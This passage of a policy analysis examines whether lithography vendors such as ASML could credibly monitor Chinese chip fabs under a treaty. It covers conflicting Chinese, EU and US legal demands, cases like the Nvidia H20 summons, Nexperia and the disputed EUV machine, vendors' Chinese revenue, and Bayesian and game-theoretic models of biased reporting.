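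玉渊谭天, a commentary account run by the Chinese state broadcaster, presents the decree as protection for more than trade. Its article *特殊时刻,两部反制新规全方位保护中国海外利益* lists data security and judicial assistance among the fields covered. Under Article 19, however, any rules in existing laws on data security, export control or judicial assistance apply first.

Article 13 of Decree 834, on supply chain security, lets the authorities act against anyone who breaches laws, regulations "or relevant state provisions" by investigating or collecting information on supply chains in China, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* (2026). The article does not define an investigation or specify which provisions count, as the law firm White & Case notes in *China issues new supply chain security regulations*. GvW reads the article as requiring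 a breach of some other Chinese law, but warns that those laws are broad enough to make a breach quite possible. Guidance from the law firm Morgan Lewis, *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026), lists extensive data collection that "may expose sensitive industrial or operational information" among the activities now at risk.

The same decree allows countermeasures against international organisations that discriminate against China's supply chains in violation of international law. If a treaty body refused China a lithography machine, China could hardly call the refusal unlawful unless the body had exceeded its powers, because China would have accepted those powers when it joined.

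### One report and three demands

Suppose an engineer from ASML's Chinese subsidiary services an immersion DUV machine in Shanghai and reports that it made 2 million exposures last year. The fab had declared 1.6 million. The report is on a server in Shanghai, and ASML has three legal duties that concern it:

- The treaty requires ASML to send the report to the treaty body in Geneva within ten days, and to nobody else.
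- The US Commerce Department licensed the visit under the MATCH Act, on condition that it receives a copy.
- China's industry ministry has classified fab output as important data and has not cleared the report for export. The Justice Ministry has also designated the American demand as improper.

If ASML sends a copy of the report to Washington, it complies with the American licence but breaks Chinese law and the treaty's confidentiality rule. If it sends the report only to Geneva, it complies with the treaty but breaks the Chinese export rule and the American licence. If it leaves the report in Shanghai, it complies only with Chinese law.

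ASML's Chinese subsidiary could probably ask the Justice Ministry for permission to comply with the American demand, because it is registered in China. The Dutch parent apparently could not, because *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026), in the bilingual text from the newsletter Sinocism, limits that exemption to "Chinese citizens or organizations".

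ASML might try to avoid the problem by having its machines send their logs to Veldhoven before any dispute arose. Article 36 of the Data Security Law covers data stored in China, so it would not clearly apply to a copy in the Netherlands. But if the output figures already counted as important data, the transfer would be illegal. Article 2 of the same law also extends liability to data handling abroad that harms China's national security. Dutch or American authorities could also obtain a copy in Veldhoven more easily.

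Nuctech, a Chinese state-owned maker of security scanners, already faces conflicting demands from the EU and China. In April 2024, European Commission officials investigating foreign subsidies inspected its offices in Poland and the Netherlands and asked for employees' emails, which were on servers in China. Nuctech refused, citing the Data Security Law, and asked two EU courts to suspend the investigation. Both declined, according to China Daily (2026). On 15 May 2026, China's Justice Ministry designated the Commission's demands as improper and forbade anyone to help carry them out. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as “Unjustified”* (2026) describes this as the first use of Decree 835.

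Neither Chinese nor EU law excuses a company for a violation that the other required, according to Mei's *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* (2026). He thinks Nuctech can escape this conflict only through an exemption from China's Justice Ministry. He also thinks Chinese penalties would be largely symbolic against European entities with no assets in China. That would not help ASML, which has staff, offices and billions of euros of business there.

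The EU courts' reasoning would also make it harder for ASML to protect the engineer's report by keeping it in Shanghai. According to Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026), the courts reasoned that the Commission could demand the emails because they were accessible from computers in Nuctech's European offices. On that view, storing the report in Shanghai would protect it from European authorities only if nobody at ASML in Europe had access to it. ASML would then have to either repair Chinese machines without showing the treaty records to its specialists in Veldhoven or keep those records separate from its repair data.

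A treaty could discourage a host state from blocking vendors' reports by adapting an approach from older EU trade cases. When Chinese banks cited confidentiality rules and withheld loan records from subsidy investigations, the Commission assumed that the loans were subsidised, and the EU courts accepted this. The treaty body could similarly presume that a fab had exceeded its declared output if the host state held back the vendor's report. Chinese negotiators would probably resist such a rule, because Chinese exporters have lost a series of cases under the EU's version since about 2010.

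### What Chinese consent would change

Chinese law leaves room for a treaty to settle these conflicts. Article 36 of the Data Security Law requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties that China has joined. Decree 835 allows China and a foreign state to resolve competing claims of jurisdiction by treaty. In May 2026 the Commerce Ministry used older blocking rules to forbid compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners. According to Reed Smith, the ministry added that the order did not affect China's international obligations. China has also admitted OPCW inspectors since the 1990s, which shows that it can accept foreign monitoring of its industry when it has agreed to the terms.

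In the Shanghai example, the treaty could list the records that a vendor may export, such as a machine's serial number, location and yearly exposures. China would agree that these are not state secrets and that collecting them is not espionage. ASML could then send its report to Geneva without breaking Chinese law. The American demand would remain, so ASML still could not comply with every party's requirements. Only the United States could remove that conflict, by exempting treaty records from its licence conditions and from compelled disclosure.

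Chinese consent would be much more useful if it covered every report in advance. If officials had to approve each report, they would learn which fab was under suspicion and could delay the report while the fab altered its records. Even with standing approval, they could invoke Article 24 of the Data Security Law, which lets the state review any data handling that may affect national security and makes its decision final. The treaty would have to bar these reviews, stop the security organs from reading engineers' notes, and prevent China from putting a vendor on the malicious entity list for what it reports. China would probably find it easier to disclose wafer counts than to accept these limits on its security powers.

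### The Nvidia summons

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip designed for China to comply with American export rules. The US government had agreed about two weeks earlier to let sales resume. The regulator told Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors", hidden features that would let an outsider track or control the chips. It cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

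Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors and no kill switches. The regulator published no technical evidence with the summons. In August Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, particularly for government work, and Nvidia told some suppliers to stop production. In September the regulator reportedly told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. By November Nvidia was describing its H20 sales as insignificant.

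The summons has two plausible explanations. Chinese officials may have feared that the United States could track or disable the chips. In that case, letting Chinese experts examine a monitoring device and its software might reassure them. But China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, and a security warning helped with that. If this was the main motive, no technical proof would have satisfied the regulator. The September order fits the second explanation better, since it stopped purchases of a different chip, but officials could have had both motives.

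The regulator was alarmed by location reporting, which is close to what a treaty would require of a lithography machine. But the proposal came from American lawmakers, and China had no say in it. The case is therefore good evidence that Beijing would object to a monitoring feature ordered by Washington, but much weaker evidence that it would object to one China had negotiated and could inspect.

### Nexperia

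The Nexperia dispute is more relevant to ASML because it involved the Dutch government and a chip company with operations in both the Netherlands and China. On 4 October 2025, days after the Dutch minister took emergency powers over the company, China's Commerce Ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished chips. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but packages about 70% of its products in China. Carmakers soon ran short of the cheap components it supplies, and Honda cut production in North America.

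The company then split in practice. The Chinese unit told its employees they could refuse outside instructions that its own management had not approved. The Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to the factory in Dongguan. China began to exempt some exports in November, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. The two halves of the company were still in dispute in 2026, even though the Dutch order was suspended.

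A vendor that monitored Chinese fabs would depend on its Chinese staff to collect data and pass them on. The split at Nexperia shows that a political quarrel, even one unrelated to monitoring, can break that link within weeks. One important difference is that Nexperia's managers in Dongguan had its Chinese owner, Wingtech, on their side, while ASML owns its Chinese subsidiary. Still, ASML's engineers in China have to obey Chinese law, and many of them could not simply move to Veldhoven if they fell out with the authorities.

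### What Chinese officials and commentators say about ASML

Chinese officials usually direct their criticism at Washington and treat ASML as a supplier under pressure. In March 2024, President Xi Jinping told Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte that no force could stop China's scientific and technological progress. When the Dutch government began requiring licenses to export two older DUV models that September, China's Commerce Ministry said it was dissatisfied and accused the United States of coercing other countries into tighter controls. It asked the Netherlands not to abuse export controls and to protect the shared interests of Chinese and Dutch companies. These statements concern access to machines and do not accuse ASML of collecting intelligence, though an allegation that the company offered to be Washington's "eyes and ears" in China gives officials a reason to wonder whether it does.

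Commentators in the state media discuss the company's motives more openly. The Global Times article *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, who thinks ASML wants to expand in China but also has to respond to American demands. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance, expects Chinese lithography machines to become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. Their remarks show what a state newspaper is willing to print, but neither man was speaking for the government or discussing a treaty. Still, if an analyst in Beijing already assumes that ASML has to yield to American demands, Chinese officials are likely to assume that those demands would also influence its reports as a treaty monitor.

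### Chinese fabs still buy the machines

The best evidence against deep Chinese distrust is that Chinese fabs still buy ASML's tools and let its engineers work on some of their most important equipment. Zhang reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that Chinese demand remained strong and that new fabs should support it in 2027 and beyond. If the Chinese government thought the engineers' presence intolerable, it could end it under any of several laws, but it has not done so.

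China accepts some foreign knowledge about its fabs in return for working machines. A repair is worth a lot to the fab, and ASML also wants the repaired machine to run well. A treaty report would bring the fab no such benefit and could lead to it losing access to future equipment. The fab also controls what an engineer sees during a repair, since it can escort him and keep production data on its own network. A monitor would need access that the fab could not restrict at will.

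Chinese fabs also have few alternatives. A chipmaker that needs many immersion DUV machines must still buy most of them abroad, even if it suspects the seller. Its purchases would be better evidence of trust if it could choose a Chinese machine of equal quality, which may start to happen around 2028, according to Xiang's forecast. The government may not leave that choice to buyers, as Nvidia's case suggests. Many Chinese technology companies wanted Nvidia's chips when officials told them to hold back.

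A small trial would be more informative than sales figures. ASML could ask a Chinese fab, with Beijing's approval, for permission to share one machine's running hours with an outside body. The figure would reveal little about the fab's products, so a refusal would suggest the objection was to reporting itself.

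## How the vendors have dealt with governments so far

Officials in Beijing and Washington would judge a vendor's promises partly by its past conduct, and most of the public record is about ASML. Governments have stopped ASML's sales, questioned its honesty and obtained data about its Chinese customers, but no vendor has yet reported on a fab to an international body.

### The licence for an EUV sale

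In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to export EUV technology to China, and press reports named SMIC as the buyer. In late 2018 and January 2019, American defence officials met their Dutch counterparts at the Dutch embassy in Washington to discuss the security risks. ASML had not shipped any machines under the licence when it expired on 30 June 2019. According to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, the Americans had persuaded the Dutch prime minister not to renew it.

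ASML lost this sale without breaking any rule. The Americans didn't need to pressure the company because they could pressure the government that licensed it. In late 2023, the Dutch government also partly revoked a licence for two DUV models bound for China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). It could stop a treaty visit in the same way if the visit needed a Dutch licence. These cases are evidence about ASML's independence, but not about whether it would report honestly, because nobody was asking it for information.

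### The DUV shipments and the "eyes and ears" allegation

ASML sold China many more DUV machines while the Dutch and American governments tightened export controls. According to unit figures obtained by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, China took 26% of ASML's immersion DUV machines in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. China's orders for the two newest models fell to zero once the Dutch controls applied, but its orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled. Some vendors told the committee that they had shipped backlogged Chinese orders because customers elsewhere cut their spending in 2023.

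Biden administration officials were deeply frustrated that ASML had accelerated shipments, legally, before some of the controls took effect, according to Hawkins and Leonard's June 2026 Bloomberg report, *US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool*.

Former Bloomberg journalists Baazil and Koc (2025) make a more serious accusation in *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world"), summarised in 3dtested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*. The Dutch and American governments had an understanding about how many more DUV machines ASML could deliver, and the company, then led by Peter Wennink, allegedly sold more than that. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, told Wennink that ASML was "venturing into dangerous territory" and that his government felt misled and humiliated. The Americans also wanted to stop ASML from servicing machines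 in China, and ASML then allegedly offered to be Washington's "eyes and ears" there.

ASML denies this. In its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), it says it is factually incorrect and "significantly misleading" to refer to an offer to act on a government's behalf, or to claim that it knowingly broke an agreement with the Dutch, American or any other government. It says it told the authors in writing before publication that statements in the book were "highly inaccurate and damaging to our reputation". It also says it obeys all applicable laws and export controls.

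ASML's denial that it offered to spy is close to unambiguous. Its denial about the shipments is narrower, since ASML could have exceeded what two governments had agreed between themselves without believing that it had made a promise of its own. Other sources support the book on the surge in shipments, but the book is the only source for the spying offer. The offer is at least plausible as a bargain, because a company about to lose access to Chinese fabs could have argued that Washington would lose a source of information too.

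If the allegation is true, ASML favoured its Chinese customers by selling them extra machines, then offered to inform on them to keep the business. Even if it is false, ASML cannot easily prove that it never made such an offer in private. A treaty body could ask for a list of everything ASML has told governments about Chinese fabs, but Beijing would have to trust ASML to make the list complete.

### Switching off machines in Taiwan

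In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. American officials had asked the Dutch and Taiwanese governments what would happen to the island's chip industry in a war. ASML and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker that owns the machines, declined to comment, so the public has no technical description of the function. The report concerned EUV machines, which ASML has never shipped to China.

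Even so, a host state would want to know whether the DUV machines on its territory have a similar function. A vendor that can switch off a machine could go beyond monitoring and punish a suspected violation, on its own initiative or on its home state's orders, before the treaty body had looked at the evidence. In the Taiwanese case, ASML reportedly gave its assurance to a government about machines that belonged to a customer.

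The remote shutdown switch may add less to ASML's power than it seems to, because EUV machines need constant upkeep from ASML's staff and the company could eventually stop them by withdrawing its engineers. A remote shutdown would be quicker and would leave the owner no time to prepare. Inspectors could check a monitoring device's software to confirm that it only records. Showing that no other part of a lithography machine accepted a command to stop would be harder, because ASML needs remote access for diagnosis and guards its software closely.

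### Customer data for a committee of Congress

The House committee's October 2025 report contains the best-documented case of vendors giving a government information about Chinese fabs. ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron, and the US companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research supplied data. Nikon and Canon were not among the suppliers of data. The report describes the five companies as cooperating with requests and does not mention subpoenas to them.

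The data covered the vendors' financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025, and included revenue from China, each vendor's 30 largest customers there, and revenue from state-owned companies and from companies on American restriction lists. SMIC's Beijing company, the memory makers YMTC and SwaySure, and two other restricted companies were among the top 30 for all five vendors. The committee also had ASML's Chinese sales by machine type and data on applications for American export licences. One vendor applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024, and received 110. The footnotes cite most of this as documents on file, so a reader cannot tell who supplied each item.

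These are commercial records. The report contains no machine logs, wafer counts or engineers' notes, and no sign that a vendor handed any over. The customer data would still help a foreign government decide which fabs to restrict, and the committee used them for that purpose when it recommended barring restricted Chinese companies from getting any allied chipmaking equipment. Chinese fab managers who read the report would learn that their suppliers had told American lawmakers how much business they did with companies like theirs.

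ASML also gave the committee technical advice that suited its own interests. Lawmakers worried that its best DUV machines could make chips at the 3 to 5 nanometre level. ASML replied that this would also require advanced deposition and etching tools, and that the yield "would likely be economically unjustifiable". That may well be right, but ASML had a commercial interest in saying so because it wanted to keep selling DUV machines. A treaty body would ask ASML similar questions about what a given fab could produce.

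The committee did not audit the figures and assumed they were accurate. It showed each vendor summaries of the relevant findings and made corrections where it thought them appropriate. Not all the data were comparable, because Applied Materials used an earlier cut-off date for the restriction lists and left out the affiliates of listed companies. The committee therefore excluded the company from several calculations. Vendors reporting under a treaty would need common definitions from the start.

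One of the recommendations closely resembles the treaty proposal, except that vendors would report to the US government instead of a treaty body. The US Commerce Department would require vendors to inspect fabs routinely and check that their machines were making only unrestricted chips. Suitable machines would carry location tracking, and vendors would report the locations to the department when they suspected a violation. If the United States adopted this plan before a treaty existed, ASML's engineers would already be inspecting fabs for the US government, and China would have good reason to reject them as neutral monitors.

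### The EUV machine that may or may not be in China

In the spring of 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's leaders at a meeting that he was concerned one of the company's EUV machines might have reached China. The meeting also covered ASML's investments in the United States. Lutnick and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, both described the meeting warmly on LinkedIn without mentioning the EUV concern.

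After an April meeting, ASML wrote a document titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China" and circulated it in Washington. According to Hawkins and Leonard, ASML said in it that 314 EUV machines were operating worldwide, that owners had taken another 26 out of service, and that none of them was in China. ASML also said that it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity" in its EUV machines, and that customers could not move one without ASML because it needs special handling. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine* adds that ASML claims to know the exact location of all 340, and that its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' fabs.

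Senior American officials, speaking anonymously for the article that made the dispute public on 19 June, told Hawkins and Leonard that they had evidence of bad faith by ASML. They alleged that the company had shipped China special equipment for transporting EUV machines, as well as components that could be used in them. They refused repeated requests for proof, citing the sensitivity of the information and its sources. They also would not say whether they had seen evidence of a complete machine, or why the government had not taken tougher action if it had such evidence.

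ASML answered that it had never sent China an EUV machine, or any parts or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine", according to Shah, Dey and Peverieri in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*. This wording doesn't cover a part that fits both DUV and EUV machines, which "could be used" in an EUV machine without being specially designed for one, or a transport frame, which isn't used *in* a machine at all. The officials' specific allegations and ASML's statement could therefore both be literally true. ASML also rejected the allegations in general terms, so the gap in its wording may be an accident of drafting, but a treaty would need to define which parts a vendor had to report.

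The Dutch government mostly took ASML's side. The trade minister, Sjoerdsma, said in June that any investigation would be up to Dutch customs and that the government had taken no action over the American claims. He called the Dutch export rules "perhaps the strictest in the entire world". Later that month he went to Washington to argue the case with Lutnick and members of Congress. According to The Economist, ASML had asked the Americans for evidence several times and received none.

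### How good ASML's evidence was

Outsiders could check part of what ASML presented. Its annual accounts give the number of EUV machines it sells, so anyone can compare the running total with the 340 in the document. The machines belong to a few chipmakers, mainly TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron. They could confirm how many they have, and American officials could probably have visited most of the sites with the help of friendly governments.

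Monitoring connections is useful for working machines. If a fab unplugged one and moved it, ASML would notice the loss of signal. But ASML receives the alert, so a government that suspected the company would still have to trust it to pass the alert on. The system is also of little help with spare parts or the 26 retired machines, which presumably no longer send anything. For those, ASML would need independently checked records of storage, dismantling and disposal.

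The fleet count was also not designed to disprove the officials' allegations, because a list of complete machines cannot show whether a crate of components went to Shanghai. The officials had accused ASML itself of bad faith, so another record from the company was unlikely to change their minds. Customs data, or a visit by outsiders who read the serial numbers on the machines, might have been more convincing.

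It's hard to know what the officials would have accepted. They may have had real intelligence that they could not reveal. They may have misread the signs of Chinese progress. Masahiro Wakasugi, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, suggested this when he noted that China was making more advanced chips with older tools. Former ASML engineers had built China's own EUV prototype, as Shah and colleagues note, so intelligence about EUV work in China need not mean that ASML had supplied a machine. Or the accusation may have been useful in bargaining. The American ambassador in The Hague had recently suggested that a favourable trade deal with the EU would "take some pressure off" the export-control bill in Congress.

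Gore-Langton recalls that American officials had voiced similar suspicions before without producing evidence. That history and the lack of any penalty make it less likely that the officials had proof of a complete machine, although a government might hold back to protect a source.

Whatever the officials' motives, the failure is discouraging for vendor monitoring because most of the conditions favoured ASML. The United States is a Dutch ally, has legal power over ASML's American subsidiaries and is home to some of the machines' owners. EUV machines are also unusually easy to track because they are the size of a school bus, weigh about 180 tonnes and need ASML's help to keep running. China could check much less of what is in ASML's records. DUV machines would be the main concern in Chinese fabs, and they are harder to track because there are far more of them and owners have long traded used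 ones.

The dispute was an imperfect test of a treaty system, though, because ASML was defending itself, while a treaty monitor would normally report on someone else. Nobody had agreed in advance what would count as enough evidence, and Lutnick did not have to support his suspicion or drop it by a certain date. A treaty could require an accusing state to show its evidence to the treaty body in confidence, and could set a deadline for the body to inspect the disputed machines. Without such rules, even a complete and accurate fleet count might not have settled the dispute.

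In 2025 a congressional committee had accepted vendors' sales figures without an audit. Those figures supported the committee's case for tighter controls, whereas the fleet count undermined Lutnick's suspicion. The comparison is imperfect because the committee and the Commerce Department are separate bodies, and much of the sales data reflected badly on the vendors that supplied it. Still, ASML should expect readers to trust its treaty reports more when they like the findings.

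### What the vendors earn in China

China's share of ASML's revenue rose from about 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024. In 2025 it was 33%, the largest of any region, according to Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). In July 2025, ASML had still expected about 25% for that year. It forecasts about 20% for 2026. Revenue from China would fall less sharply than its share, from about €10.8 billion to about €9 billion, because ASML's sales elsewhere have grown so fast. By October the company expected total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for the year, according to 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026).

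Vendor monitoring would depend on service visits, so income from servicing and upgrading machines also matters. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* shows this income rising from €6.5 billion in 2024 to €8.2 billion in 2025. It reached €5.25 billion in the first half of 2026, according to ASML (2026), and another €3.29 billion in the third quarter, so the nine-month total already exceeded that for all of 2025. ASML expects growth of about 50% for the full year, to about €12 billion. Much of the growth comes from upgrades to EUV machines, so China accounts for little of the increase. But ASML has a repair centre in Beijing, and it applied for American licences to supply SwaySure, another restricted fab, SiEn, and its own Chinese repair subsidiaries. The US Commerce Department had approved none of these applications when the House committee reviewed them.

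The other large vendors depend on China at least as much. The House committee put the five companies' combined Chinese revenue in 2024 at $38 billion, which was 39% of their worldwide revenue and 66% more than in 2022. The table breaks this down by company, using accounts for financial years that ended at different times in 2024. The figures for ASML and Tokyo Electron are converted at the committee's exchange rates, and all figures are rounded.

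| Vendor | Home state | Revenue from China, 2024 | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | $11.6 billion | 36% |
| Applied Materials | United States | $10.1 billion | 37% |
| Lam Research | United States | $6.3 billion | 42% |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | $5.8 billion | 44% |
| KLA | United States | $4.2 billion | 43% |

Nikon and Canon also sell lithography machines in China, but both have large camera businesses, and Canon sells printers and medical equipment as well. Losing Chinese chip customers would hurt either company less than it would hurt a specialist like Tokyo Electron.

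About 69% of the five vendors' Chinese revenue in 2024 came from state-owned companies. If the vendors monitored fabs in China, the Chinese state would therefore also be, directly or indirectly, their largest customer there. A vendor that reported against one fab could lose orders from many others, even if the treaty protected it from legal retaliation.

### Customers, licences and rivals

These sums give a vendor a reason to protect Chinese fabs. Zhang reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of competing technology. He could be right, but he was also defending about a fifth of ASML's sales.

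American vendors have also protected their Chinese business when the rules allowed it. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to Chinese companies already on restriction lists fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that the US government had listed by February 2025 rose by about $2 billion. The House committee suspects that Lam moved its business to substitutes that American officials had not yet listed, but it does not accuse Lam or any other vendor of breaking the law. A vendor that follows the exact wording of export controls may read its reporting duties just as narrowly, so the treaty would have to spell them out.

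ASML also has a reason to please the governments that license its exports. Roughly 80% of its sales are outside China, including all of its EUV business, which relies on American components and serves several American customers. *US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China*, an article about the Lutnick dispute, argues that a single illegal EUV sale would put at risk both ASML's legal Chinese business and its standing. That makes deliberate smuggling by ASML unlikely. ASML's dependence on licences also gives the officials who can grant or refuse them strong influence over what the company reports.

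ASML may depend less on China than it would seem from China's share of its revenue. In 2022 Wennink said that if China were excluded, chipmakers would build the fabs somewhere else after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, made a similar argument that year. Both men were reassuring investors and may have exaggerated, but ASML's rising sales in 2026, with a smaller share from China, fit what they said. If ASML had to choose between the two governments, it would probably lose less by offending Beijing.

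The third interest concerns Chinese rivals. Fouquet said in October 2026 that Chinese lithography makers posed no competitive threat because they had made little progress and lacked drive, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). This fits Dassen's warning about the MATCH Act, since Chinese makers have less reason to hurry while fabs can still buy from ASML. Both statements support ASML's case for continued sales. A treaty body would want to know how many wafers a Chinese DUV machine could expose, and ASML's experts would be among the best placed to estimate this. However, they have reason to rate the machine poorly in a trade debate, and would have reason to rate it highly if they wanted the treaty to restrict its maker.

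ASML would have several interests at stake in monitoring SwaySure, which is among the largest Chinese customers of all five vendors. American officials accuse ASML of helping SwaySure to withstand American restrictions, though they have given no details. SwaySure's owner, an investment arm of the Shenzhen city government, also owns SiCarrier, a toolmaker that wants to replace ASML in Chinese fabs. If ASML reported that SwaySure had broken a production limit, it would endanger its own sales to SwaySure, please American officials and hurt a rival's owner. Clearing SwaySure would protect those sales but anger some of the officials who decide on ASML's licences.

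## When a monitor with a stake can be believed: models and field studies

A reader can learn something from a vendor's report even if the vendor has a stake in it. How much depends on how likely the vendor would have been to send the same report if the truth had been different. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. In its odds form, for a fab that may be violating a treaty, it reads:

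odds of a violation after the report = odds before the report × (chance of this report if there is a violation ÷ chance of this report if there is none)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% chance of a violation means odds of 1 to 9. Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. If the vendor would send the same report whatever the fab had done, the ratio is 1 and the report does not change the reader's odds of a violation.

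### Two readers of the same report

Suppose two officials, Reader A and Reader B, each see a 10% chance that a Chinese fab is exceeding its production limit. The vendor can raise an alarm or stay silent. Reader A thinks the vendor hides some violations to protect its sales, and so considers an alarm fairly likely if there is a violation and very unlikely otherwise. Reader B thinks the vendor raises false alarms under American pressure. The chances in the table are invented for illustration.

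| | Chance of an alarm if there is a violation | Chance of an alarm if there is none | Belief in a violation after an alarm | Belief in a violation after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader A** | 0.6 | 0.02 | 77% | 4.3% |
| **Reader B** | 0.95 | 0.3 | 26% | 0.8% |

For Reader A, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.02, or 30. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 30 gives odds of 3.3 to 1, or a probability of about 77%. For Reader B, the ratio is only 0.95 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.2, so the probability rises only to 26%. The vendor's silence reassures Reader A only moderately, because he thinks it would miss or hide 40% of violations. Reader B puts that share at 5%, so silence leaves her almost certain that the fab is complying.

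Each reader gives most weight to the report that goes against the interest he or she attributes to the vendor. Reader A thinks the vendor loses money by raising an alarm, so he can hardly explain one except by a violation. Reader B can explain the same alarm by supposing that Washington wanted it. ASML's actual motives therefore affect a report's credibility only as far as they shape the interest that readers presume.

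Reader A resembles the American officials who doubted ASML's count of its EUV machines in 2026, and Reader B resembles a Chinese official who has read that ASML offered to be Washington's "eyes and ears". Washington would therefore be more likely than Beijing to believe a vendor's alarm, and less likely to be reassured by its silence. This is awkward for a treaty, because Beijing would have to accept an alarm before it corrected a fab, and Washington would have to accept an all-clear before it stopped pressing for restrictions.

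The formula also shows which improvements would help. If the vendor were certain to detect every violation, Reader B's estimate after an alarm would rise only from 26% to 27%. If she believed it raised false alarms 5% of the time instead of 30%, her estimate would rise to 68%. If Reader A thought the vendor would report 95% of violations instead of 60%, its silence would lower his estimate to about 0.6%. A treaty body would therefore have to show China that the vendor rarely raises false alarms, and show the United States that it rarely conceals violations.

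A second source can help too. Suppose an inspector whom Reader B trusts more, with alarm chances of 0.9 and 0.05, also raises an alarm. The ratio of those chances is 18, which raises her estimate from 26% to 86%. But she can multiply the two ratios only if the inspector's errors are unrelated to the vendor's. An inspector who only reads the vendor's log would repeat any falsehood in it.

The example treats the vendor like an instrument with fixed error rates. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) explains that the political scientist Randall Calvert modelled biased advisers in much this way in 1985 and found that advice against an adviser's known bias is highly informative. But a vendor can anticipate how readers will react. It might report a few small violations by unimportant customers to earn a reputation for candour, then hide a large one. Game theorists therefore ask which reports a sender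 would still choose to make once the reader has allowed for the sender's motives.

### Talk that the reader cannot check

The standard model of unverifiable statements, which economists call "cheap talk", comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows a number and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender faces no penalty for lying, and the receiver has no way to check the message. The two want somewhat different actions, and the receiver knows the size of the difference.

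Suppose a treaty body knows that a fab has exceeded its allowance by between 0 and 100,000 wafers, with every figure equally likely. The body will cut the fab's future allowance by its best estimate of the excess. The vendor knows the true excess and wants the cut to be 10,000 wafers smaller than that. Each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the difference between the actual cut and the cut it wants.

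The vendor cannot credibly report the exact figure. If the body believed exact figures, the vendor would subtract 10,000 from each. The body would learn to add 10,000 back, and the vendor would then subtract more. Only a vague statement is credible, in this case whether the excess is above or below 70,000. The body then cuts the midpoint of the reported range, which is 85,000 wafers for "above" and 35,000 for "below". If the true excess is exactly 70,000, the vendor would like a cut of 60,000, which is 25,000 from either outcome, so it has no reason to prefer one statement to the other. It prefers to say "below" when the excess is lower and "above" when it is higher, so it reports truthfully.

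Sobel and Crawford proved that communication always takes the form of ranges like these when the two sides' interests differ. The closer the interests, the finer the ranges can be. With the same numbers, a vendor that wanted a cut only 2,000 wafers too small could distinguish up to five ranges, while one that wanted it 25,000 or more too small could convey nothing. The treaty body would then do best to ignore the vendor.

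The body in this example also knows the direction and size of the vendor's bias. It would know neither for ASML, whose Chinese sales and American licences give it opposing incentives.

### Records that the reader can check

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) studies a sender who can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. The example is a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He may describe them precisely, vaguely or not at all, but everything he says must be true, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because false advertising is illegal. The buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible.

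In this setting the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer's decision. The same reasoning applies to a lithography machine whose counter shows 1.6, 1.8 or 2 million exposures, when the fab has declared 1.6 million and the vendor wants the fab to look innocent. If the counter shows 1.6 million, the vendor will present the reading, so a treaty body that receives no reading can rule out 1.6 million. A vendor with a reading of 1.8 million then gains by presenting it too, since otherwise the body will suspect 2 million. That leaves 2 million as the only reading a vendor might withhold, so the vendor gains nothing by withholding it. The body can therefore learn the true count from a biased vendor by assuming the worst about any missing reading.

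That is a much better outcome than cheap talk allows, but it needs strong assumptions. The buyer has to be able to tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom admits that this takes verification to an extreme, because the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A treaty body could meet this condition for a counter that every machine is known to have, but not for an engineer's suspicions, because nobody outside the company would know that he had any.

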